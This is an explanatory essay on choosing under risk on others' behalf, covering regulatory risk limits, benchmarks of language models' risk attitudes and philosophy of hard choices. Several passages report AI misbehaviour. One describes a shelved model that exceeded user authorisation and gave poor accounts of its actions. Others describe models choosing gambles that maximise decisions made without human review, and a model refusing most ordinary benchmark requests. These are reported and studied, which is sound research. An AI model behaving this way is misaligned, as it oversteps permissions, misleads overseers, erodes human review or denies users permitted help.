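In her 2017 paper *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Lara Buchak proposed a principle for choosing on behalf of another person. The chooser should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Thoma finds the principle attractive as a way of being cautious with somebody else's prospects.

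Under this rule, if r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, the surgeon with an unconscious patient should choose the certain ten years unless the chance of thirty is above 58 per cent. If r(p) = p³ is also reasonable, the chance has to be above 69 per cent. At 65 per cent, the decision depends on how much caution is reasonable, and the surgeon needs a further argument to determine that.

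The rule can also serve most people badly. Suppose the chance of thirty years is 50 per cent, and nine patients in ten would take it. If the surgeon chooses the certain ten years for everyone, patients live five years less on average so that one in ten can avoid a gamble they would have refused. Defenders can reply that imposing an unwanted danger on someone is worse than denying them a gamble they would have liked. That is plausible when the two groups are similar in size, but less so at nine to one. Learning what the patient would want would often help more than a better default, and the surgeon may be able to ask the family.

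Buchak used the rule to argue about how a society should distribute its goods. She imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they will occupy. If they choose cautiously, they give extra weight to the interests of whoever turns out to be worst off. The philosopher Jacob Nebel replied in 2020 that extending this reasoning to policies with uncertain results can lead us to choose options that everyone affected would reject, or that are guaranteed to produce a worse distribution.

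The rule gives even less guidance when people's interests conflict. At the rescue centre, the victim of Accident 1 wants the team to come to her, and the victims of Accident 2 want it to come to them. Knowing the most cautious attitude to risk among them would not help the coordinator, because each of the four would ask for the team however cautious they were.

### Official limits on tolerable risk

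A regulator can avoid guessing at individual attitudes by publishing a limit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees safety at work, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They refer to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in special circumstances | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
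| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the middle band, an employer has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a machine guard would last ten years and halve the yearly risk of death for each of 20 workers, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. It would prevent 20 × 10 × 1/4,000 = 0.05 deaths on average. If the guard costs £60,000, the employer would spend £1.2 million for each death prevented. HSE's 2001 document valued preventing a death at about £1 million. The guard costs slightly more than its benefit is worth, but not grossly more, so the employer should fit it. If it cost £2.5 million, or £50 million for each death prevented, the employer could refuse. HSE gives no formula for the cases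 in between, so inspectors and courts have to judge them.

The Health and Safety Executive's limits on individual risk take account of consent and how fairly risk is shared, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. The regulator tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who chose the job and are paid for it, as for neighbours on whom a company imposes the danger. A limit for each individual also prevents a factory from concentrating its fumes on one household, however few deaths that would cause overall.

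HSE is especially cautious about large accidents. It regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 people causes an average of one death a century. By contrast, if 500 neighbours each faced a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, an average of five would die each century without anyone's risk exceeding the individual limit. A risk-neutral regulator would worry more about the risk to the neighbours.

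HSE chose its limit for workers partly by looking at the risks that people in the most dangerous occupations already ran. This comparison shows what risks workers put up with, perhaps because they had no better job to go to, but not whether the limit is right. Publishing the limit does at least let workers and neighbours see what risk the regulator has accepted for them, and gives them a specific figure to dispute.

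### Developers who set their own bar

Douglas and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition covers how large a risk is, but not who bears it or how much is acceptable. The EU leaves much of that judgement to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

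A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as a model helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The developer must allow a margin for error and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Each developer must write and justify its own criteria, whereas HSE names a number that applies to every employer.

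This gives a company that profits from a release considerable influence over the danger other people face. A practical reason for this is that developers know their own models best, and no regulator has records for new kinds of AI comparable to the decades of records of deaths at work that HSE could draw on. OpenAI's experience suggests that the field is far from a figure like 1 in 10,000. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

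OpenAI's existing thresholds mostly concern what its models can do. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold meant that OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards, but it did not settle how high the chance of those safeguards failing would have to be to make a release unacceptable.

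In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it gave a proper account of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

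The evaluations measured the model's behaviour, and OpenAI had to decide whether that behaviour was good enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model exceeds its instructions in 2 per cent of tasks and the new one in 3 per cent. Another laboratory could repeat the test and get much the same result. Both models pass if the limit is 5 per cent and fail if it is 1 per cent. If a new model must be no worse than the last one, only the new model fails, but the company could have released it by comparing it with a worse predecessor. More testing would make the 3 per cent figure more precise, but it would not show which standard to use.

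Choosing a bar also means weighing the model's benefits. A model that oversteps slightly more often might also find more dangerous software flaws, so users who never gave it access to anything important could reasonably want it released. But an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage the files or accounts of people who have never used it, so they would bear some of the risk. OpenAI's decision protected these people and put the company at some disadvantage, but they had no say in where it set the bar.

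## The risk attitudes of AI systems and how to set them

When a company releases a model, it accepts some risk on other people's behalf. The model then makes or recommends risky choices, and those choices reflect some attitude to risk even if nobody at the company picked one.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (2025) describes a woman whose mammogram was negative apart from a minor problem with the image. A needle biopsy was also negative, but the image was still slightly fuzzy, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. She got a second medical opinion, considered the risk of infection and the pain of recovery, and declined the test. Twenty-five years later she was still free of cancer.

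Paté-Cornell says the decision turned out to be right, but the outcome is weak evidence that it was a good decision. If the chance of cancer was 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 women who declined would not have had it. The patient also had more information than the system about her health and her family's medical history, so her choice may partly reflect a different estimate of the probability.

If they had both put the probability of cancer at 1 per cent, surgery would be worthwhile under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold rule only if missing a cancer were at least 99 times as bad as operating unnecessarily. A patient who thinks it is 50 times as bad should decline. The system's recommendation depends on a ratio of this kind, which the patient never sees. Paté-Cornell argues that there is no "right" risk attitude, and that patients may follow such a system because it has more information than they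 do, without considering that its recommendations may also be more cautious than they would want.

A diagnostic system could report the 1 per cent and leave the decision to the patient, but a system that acts by itself doesn't have this option. A self-driving car, for example, has to keep some distance from the car in front, and any distance trades journey time against the chance of a crash.

Paté-Cornell assumes that designers have written the system's caution into a utility function, where people can find and change it. She imagines a knob that lets a passenger set a self-driving car's aversion to risk, though she worries about who would be liable if the car crashed on a risky setting. A language model has no such function to look up, so researchers have to infer its attitude to risk from its choices.

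### Twenty tokens or nothing

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as just as good as a gamble. Their basic gamble offers a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens (imaginary points) and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers had each model choose between this gamble and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, repeated each choice 50 times, and fitted a curve to find the amount at which the model would take the sure option half the time.

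A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10, the two options are equally good on average. If the model takes the sure amount there too, the curve crosses the halfway point at about 9.5, so a score of 9.5 counts as neutral and a lower score means more caution.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. If every token is equally valuable, GPT-4.1's score corresponds to r(p) = p<sup>1.4</sup> in Buchak's theory. But the test cannot distinguish pure risk aversion from a tendency to value each additional token less than the last.

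Mikaelson and colleagues do not know what in the models' training caused this change, but they think newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together, and both make the calculation easier.

However, most of the older models could already do the arithmetic. When they chose the option with the lower expected value in more realistic scenarios, they had usually worked out that value correctly and then let details of the situation outweigh it. Newer models mention those details less. Among choices that did maximise expected value, the share of replies that ignored the situation altogether rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. (A model's written explanation may not reflect how it actually reached its choice.)

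A calculation should also give the same answer however someone words the question. The researchers varied the prompt in nearly 70 ways, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance", and also changed the order and format of the options. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. The certainty equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 differed by 0.95 tokens depending on which option came first, and by 1.46 depending on whether the researchers presented the sure amounts together or separately. These stability scores measure variation, so a higher score means a less stable model, although one sentence in the paper says the reverse.

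### Who benefits and how much is at stake

In another version of the test, the researchers told models to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI system. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate what that person or system would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents of six of the nine models:

| | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
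| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five were more cautious for a person than for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and the three models not shown made no meaningful distinction.

A score of 9.5 is probably a poor estimate of what most people would want. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions. People may care less about imaginary tokens than about money, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not become more cautious even when the prompt said each token was worth 10 dollars to the person.

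In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both became more cautious as the sums grew. The researchers offered gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times their average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 per cent less than the average to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10 per cent less at $10 and 24 per cent less at $10 million, which means it would settle for about $7.6 million rather than take an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models' caution cannot come from miscalculating it. A firm that tested a model only with small sums could badly misjudge how it would handle large ones.

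### Legal duties and human oversight

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 scenarios that were more realistic, on subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI system's access to computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly chose as they would have with bare numbers, even when the scenario raised legal or moral considerations. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13.

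One scenario puts the model in charge of a teachers' pension fund. The model can choose a certain return of 5.5 per cent a year or an investment with an even chance of returning 12 per cent or 2 per cent, which averages 7. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse here too. In one reply to a version with a slightly higher safe return, Opus 5 gave three reasons: the fund owes fixed pensions, a shortfall would hurt people too late in life for them to recover, and those people had not agreed to the gamble.

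In another scenario, an AI system chooses between a sure and a risky option for how many of every 100 decisions it can make without human review. The risky option gives an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 instead. When the guaranteed number was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared it with the average of 45 and chose the risky option.

The benchmark records Opus 5's choice as risk aversion, but Opus 5 explained the choice by writing that human review catches its errors, so more autonomy is not necessarily better. Someone who doubts that 80 is a good outcome has a reason other than caution to refuse the gamble. The other two models may be risk-neutral, or they may simply have treated a number in the prompt as something to maximise. The second possibility is more worrying for an operator deciding whether to give a system more freedom.

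Anthropic's later model, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. It refused every request in some of the tests where it had to choose for itself, and 69 per cent of requests when it chose for a person and the tokens had no stated value. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. The wording of the requests probably set off a safety filter. In Mikaelson and colleagues' scenario about human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89 per cent of requests when the gamble came first and only 1 per cent when the sure option did, although the order does not change the risk. They describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing is not the safe choice, since the user does not get the sure amount.

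All the benchmark's gambles have even odds, so it gives no direct evidence about how a model treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The researchers have also not yet tested whether a model's choices in these hypothetical gambles predict what it does when it can act.

### A narrower range than people

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a simulated drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money between investments. The participants also rated the danger in each case from 0 to 100. By comparing choices made at the same danger rating, the researchers could distinguish a model that underestimates danger from one that is willing to accept more of it.

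Five of the six models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a consistent attitude to risk, which is a generous reading of a sample of six. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two was only 0.33, which could easily be due to chance.

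Their finding is compatible with the large shifts that Mikaelson and colleagues found in Opus 5. A model can be more cautious than its rivals on every task and still be much more cautious about pensions than about crops. A buyer can use the ranking to choose between models, but not to predict how cautious the chosen model will be on a given task.

The models' attitudes also covered only a narrow part of the human range. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a sample of six usually spans a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 100 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, that played a game of foraging near a predator. Without instructions to adopt a personality, the agents were more cautious than people and differed less from one another.

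Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out the preferences of the people who give it. Their experiment did not test this, and the companies have not released the training data that would let outsiders check it.

### Instructions and further training

The simplest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to specify one in the prompt. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use. In one question, the choices are $1,000 in cash, a 50 per cent chance of $5,000, a 25 per cent chance of $10,000 or a 5 per cent chance of $100,000. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23, which counts as average risk tolerance. An aggressive prompt raised its score to 45 and a cautious one lowered it to 16. The other models' scores moved in the same directions, some much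 less.

A particular degree of caution is harder to produce. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a scale of seven prompts, including "mild preference for certainty" and "strong preference for certainty", but a user who wants to give up at most 10 per cent of the expected gain cannot tell which one to pick. Wang and colleagues instead gave the models up to 40 examples of choices that a person with a specific utility function would make, but the models' own choices came no closer to the target.

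Further training on such examples worked much better. Models trained with the more successful of two methods matched the target in 85 to 98 per cent of new choices between two options. But the training examples were about money, and the models' answers changed much more on financial risks than on health or ethical ones. The models were also small, and larger ones may follow a precise instruction better.

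Developers can therefore give a model roughly the risk attitude they want, at least for one kind of decision. They still need to know the user's attitude.

### Learning an attitude or offering a choice

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, compare two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and should act as she would, which it tries to do by learning her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool only has to bring about good results for its user. Its developer fixes its attitude to risk, and the user picks from a range of labelled versions.

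Their model for the second design is the choice of funds in a pension plan. The broker Charles Schwab illustrates three portfolios with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| $10,000 grows to | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Maximum loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

An investor can use this table without knowing any decision theory, by asking herself whether she could put up with losing 44 per cent of her savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers of travel assistants could publish similar figures, such as the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Thousands of people would use each version of an assistant, so it would soon have an informative record, which a proxy calibrated to one person lacks.

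The case for a proxy depends on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if she is cautious only to make sure she ends up with enough money, but if she also cares about not running such risks, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer. A proxy is more attractive if people care about risk in this second way. It is also more attractive for tasks in which others will treat the system's actions as the user's own, such as answering email.

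A proxy has to get its information from somewhere, and the obvious source is what the user has done in the past. Clatterbuck and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on that alone:

- The record may leave out the options she rejected. A traveller who always reaches the airport three hours early may be cautious, or there may be only one bus.
- The system may read too much into it. If she bought one share without looking at the alternatives, she did not prefer it to all of them.
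- People are not consistent. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.
- A series of choices can work against the user's own aims. Someone who picks the safest investment every year may end up with too little to retire on, which is the outcome she most wanted to avoid.

Clatterbuck and colleagues are more critical of asking people to choose between hypothetical lotteries. People's choices vary with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the way the researcher asks, and they predict real behaviour poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider real behaviour a more valid guide. They also report that, in a survey of 22,000 people in Germany, asking people how willing they were in general to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude.

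That answer is precise enough to choose between three labelled versions, but not to tell a proxy exactly how early to leave for the airport. An assistant could then adjust as it goes. After a missed connection, for example, it could say the chance of this had been 20 per cent and ask whether the user still wants it to make such choices. This is better than asking her to rate the trip, because a low rating might only mean she was unlucky.

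For most purposes, a labelled choice with some room for adjustment looks like the better design, because users and outsiders can check it. But the labels would have to be specific. The label "neutral" would fit GPT-5.6 Sol for a $10 gamble but not for a $10 million one, and Opus 5 would need different labels for different subjects. Developers would also have to set limits on the range. Schwab's table has no all-share portfolio, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that it would be responsible to offer an assistant that puts a client's savings into lottery tickets.

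### One attitude for millions of users

Suppose a million people each ask the same assistant whether to take a certain £1,000 or an even chance of £2,200. A risk-neutral assistant recommends the gamble to all of them, because it is worth £1,100 on average. If everyone follows the advice and the results are independent, they end up about £100 million better off in total than if they had all taken the £1,000, but about 500,000 of them get nothing. If 600,000 of the users would have preferred the certain £1,000, about 300,000 of those users get nothing from a gamble they did not want.

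The large total was a good argument for risk-neutrality when a regulator was trying to save as many lives as possible. It is a weaker argument here because the winners do not share their gains with the losers. A cautious assistant would make the opposite mistake by talking the other 400,000 users out of a gamble they would have liked.

A shared attitude to risk can also deprive people of information. When farmers differ in how cautious they are, the bolder ones plant a new drought-resistant crop first, and their neighbours see how it does. If every farmer follows the same advice, either nobody tries the crop or everybody depends on it before anyone knows whether it works.

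The assistant's risk attitude may also affect people who never use it. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many bold AI agents could drive up prices and push cautious people into taking more risk than they like, just as speeding traffic pushes a careful driver to go faster. They add that a few companies would in effect be making decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters cannot remove a model for taking too many risks, the way they can remove a president.

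Some uniformity is harmless or even helpful. Many people probably invest their retirement savings too cautiously, and a bolder standard recommendation could leave most of them better off. Doctors who follow the same guideline also give similar advice, but a patient can tell her doctor what she fears or find another doctor. Switching to another company's model may make less difference if most models fall within the narrow range that Sun and colleagues found.

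Letting users change the setting would prevent much of this loss, but many will never change it, so the developer still has to choose a default. Buchak's rule for people whose attitude to risk is unknown favours the most cautious reasonable setting. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this already assumes a strong aversion to risk, because it treats exposing someone to a loss as far worse than denying them a gain. Choosing the cautious default doesn't avoid the problem, because that choice also expresses an attitude to risk.

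## Choices between values that share no common scale

A person can know how much risk she will accept and still be unable to choose, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement, and she knows what each would be like. Neither seems better for her overall, but she would not call them equally good and toss a coin.

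In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) describes a typical hard choice as one in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Even choosing a dessert can be hard in this sense, while a choice as important as marrying someone you love can be easy.

### What can leave a choice open

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, describe how the Pythagoreans discovered that whole numbers cannot express the ratio of a square's side to its diagonal. No unit of length, however small, fits into both a whole number of times, even though the diagonal is longer than the side.

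Values can be like this too. In Chang's usage, two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. There is no unit for comparing a slice of apple pie with a lifetime's achievement, but anyone can see which adds more to a life. The lack of a unit therefore doesn't make a choice hard by itself. (Many other philosophers call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal.)

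Philosophers have several competing explanations of what does make a choice hard. A tie is the one they most need to rule out:

| | What is true of the two careers | Would slightly higher pay in law settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | They are exactly equally good | Yes |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she does not know which | Not necessarily |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | No |
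| Indeterminacy | "Better career" is too vague to give a definite answer | Not necessarily |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No |

### The small-improvement argument

The last column of the table is the basis of an argument that the philosopher Joseph Raz made well known in 1986, using the careers of a lawyer and a clarinettist. For law and philosophy, it goes like this:

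1. The legal career is neither better nor worse for this woman than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra £1,000 a year is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. The two original careers were therefore not equally good.

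Together with the first premise, this means that neither career is better and the two are not equal. All the comparisons must concern the same thing, which here is how good each career would be for her. If money made no difference to that, the second premise would be false.

Someone who blames ignorance will reject the first premise. They can say that philosophy may be slightly better for her, that £1,000 is too little to close the gap, and that she can't tell. Chang answers with cases where ignorance is hard to believe. In one, a diner tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and only has to say which tastes better to her at that moment. She finds neither better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it better than the sorbet.

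The reply works better for desserts than for careers. Nobody can sample two whole careers, and the woman may be wrong about how much she would enjoy either. Chang says that people can be certain enough for practical purposes, and that if the relation between the options explains some hard choices, it may explain others. That is reasonable, but it does not refute a sceptic who insists that one career is better even if nobody can tell which. The sceptic's answer is of little use to the woman, though, because if no test can reveal the better career, she can only weigh the reasons.

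### Whether the options can still be compared

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks that he overlooked a fourth relation, parity, and argues for it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out her argument in steps:

1. Neither artist is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful sculptor, because Mozart is far more creative.
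3. A chain of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect.
4. Such a small difference cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable.
5. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.

If two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity. Elson objects that her argument for such cases resembles an ancient fallacy: someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with £1 million is not rich. The mistake is to treat the lack of a sharp boundary as the lack of any boundary. Chang had replied that hard cases are not just borderline cases of "more creative". Elson points out that "comparable with Mozart" could itself have a blurred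 boundary, which her reply does not rule out. He seems right, and if he is, the chain of small steps in her argument does not establish parity.

Chang also argues that people deliberating about careers sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one, and that this conclusion would have no basis if the careers were incomparable. Raz disagrees because he thinks a choice can be rational as long as the person has a reason for it and the alternative is not better. The case for parity over incomparability therefore depends on what makes a choice rational, which is just as disputed.

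Parity is at least a coherent idea. In Chang's account, the difference between two options can have a size and a direction. If one option is better, the difference favours it. If the options are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, they differ a good deal in the kind of value they offer, but the difference favours neither.

### Vagueness and missing preferences

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome thinks hard choices need no fourth relation beyond "better", "worse" and "equally good". He discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey were easy, and staying would definitely be better if it were nearly hopeless. In between, Broome says, "better" has borderline cases, just as "redder" does.

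Suppose that reasonable ways of making "better" precise differ on the chance of reaching Britain above which leaving is better than staying, putting it between 30 and 70 per cent. At 50 per cent, leaving is better on some of these meanings and staying is better on others. The same is true at 51 per cent, so the small improvement does not make leaving better on all of them. Yet on each precise meaning, one option is better or they are equal. *The small improvement argument*, a 2008 paper, therefore argues that the argument it is named after cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

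Broome used to rely on a principle about borderline cases. If staying is definitely not better than leaving, and it is unclear whether leaving is better than staying, then leaving is definitely better. This would rule out parity with vague boundaries, because such cases would lie along the boundary. But Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who likes to take his holidays in large countries. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle makes France definitely the better destination, which implies that France is definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

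Broome still thinks vagueness fits the cases better. Leaving seems to get gradually closer to being the better option as the journey gets easier. Vagueness explains this, because more and more of the precise meanings favour leaving. Within a zone of parity, leaving is definitely not better at any point, and it is harder to say what is increasing.

Chang objects that if the question were merely vague, the student could settle it by fixing the meaning of "better" however he liked, and that this understates how hard his choice is. Her objection is not decisive. An arbitrary decision may seem wrong because his mother and his country are at stake, which is true whichever account is right.

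Other philosophers look at the chooser's preferences. The woman may not have a preference between the two careers yet, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition of completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a related proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which one option is better when reason requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par when reason allows people to prefer either. This makes parity easier to understand and explains how two sensible people can agree about everything else and still choose different careers.

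### Why a weighted score cannot represent parity

Many computer systems compare options by scoring them on several criteria and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose we rate careers in law and philosophy from 0 to 10 for pay and interest. Law gets 8 for pay and 3 for interest, while philosophy gets 3 for pay and 8 for interest. If each criterion has a weight of 0.5, both careers total 5.5, so the system reports a tie.

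If the pay in law improves slightly, law's rating becomes (8.1, 3) and its total rises to 5.55. The system now recommends law, although the woman still finds neither career better. Changing the weights doesn't help. If pay counts for 51 per cent, law wins by 5.55 to 5.45 even before the rise. Any two totals are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, the slightest increase in one makes it larger than the other. A more complicated formula has the same problem if it gives each option a single number.

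A programmer could treat totals within 0.2 of each other as on a par. The better-paid legal career would then correctly count as on a par with philosophy, but it would also count as on a par with the original legal career, which is the same job with lower pay. An extra rule could correct this, but the result could not be a single list from best to worst. Philosophy would have no proper place in such a list, because it is on a par with both versions of the legal career and one of those is better than the other.

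Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that a machine could learn to recognise parity only from new and much more complex data. Parity is a relation between two options, so people would have to label pairs instead of rating each option separately.

### Goodman's limit on AI

The philosopher Bryce Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity restricts what AI can ever do:

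1. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number.
2. Numbers of this kind cannot represent options that are on a par.
3. People sometimes face options that are on a par.
4. AI therefore cannot resolve those choices.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building safe AI that learns what people value by watching what they choose. Goodman concludes that such a system may infer a ranking that does not exist. If Alice takes the pie, the system infers that she likes it at least as much as the sorbet, but she may have found the two on a par. Goodman adds that people often form preferences as they choose.

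There is a slight gap between the first two steps of his argument, because the number used in training need not be a score for the options. Developers could train a system to sort pairs of careers into "first better", "second better", "equal" and "on a par", and give it one point for each label that matches the judgement of careful people. The objective function would still produce a single number, but that number would measure how accurate the labels were. Parity therefore limits the many systems that choose by scoring the options, but not every possible machine.

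Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60 of 100 female applicants and 40 of 100 male applicants would do a job well. A perfectly accurate system recommends those 60 women and 40 men. Everyone who would do well gets a recommendation, whatever their sex, but women are recommended at a higher rate. Recommending 50 of each would equalise the rates, but it would reject ten suitable women and accept ten unsuitable men. The system cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness. Goodman says that the two are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

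The two ideas do conflict, but that does not show that they are on a par. If a bad appointment could kill someone, as with an air traffic controller, recommending only suitable people may be plainly better. People can also keep disagreeing when one side has the stronger reasons. Goodman is right that somebody has to choose a definition before the system can apply it.

### Wang on identifying hard choices

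Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026) describes two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or from a choice with a clear winner. The resolution problem is that even an agent that could identify a hard choice could not settle it the way people do.

One of the two main ways agents handle several objectives is to add up weighted scores. A self-driving car, for example, weights safety, comfort and progress, and follows the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in tests, and Wang notes that nobody presents the weights as a considered view of how to share out risk.

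Other agents use Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This keeps both law (8, 3) and philosophy (3, 8). But it would also keep both a job rated (10, 2.9) and one rated (1, 3), although hardly anyone would hesitate between them. The fact that two options both remain therefore does not show that the choice between them is hard.

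The method can still rule out some options. Wang describes a study of American liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the longer journey can damage the organ. The researchers identified the rules that did worse than another rule on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

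Wang thinks the identification problem makes AI agents harder to align with people's values. If no exact set of weights is correct, an agent that needs exact weights cannot follow those values faithfully. Data about people's choices can also mislead it, because a traveller's booking is the same whether they preferred Lisbon to Barcelona all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking the matter over. Trust is another issue, since we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy.

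Large language models can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang largely sets them aside, arguing that they play the part of a decision-maker and have no objectives of their own at stake. But a model that can act should not be set aside so quickly, because if it books the flight to Lisbon, it has made the choice as far as the traveller is concerned. Wang's stronger point is that studies of these models have not distinguished incommensurability from indifference or doubt, and that few people could label training examples reliably enough to teach a model the difference.

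### Several sets of weights

As a possible solution to the identification problem, Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each representing a permissible way to trade one objective against another. The agent has a preference only if all of them agree. Here are the totals for the two careers with two sets of weights:

| Career (pay, interest) | Pay counts for 45% | Pay counts for 55% |
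|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (3, 8) | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Law (8, 3) | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Law, slightly better paid (8.1, 3) | 5.30 | 5.81 |
| Law, much better paid (9.2, 3) | 5.79 | 6.41 |

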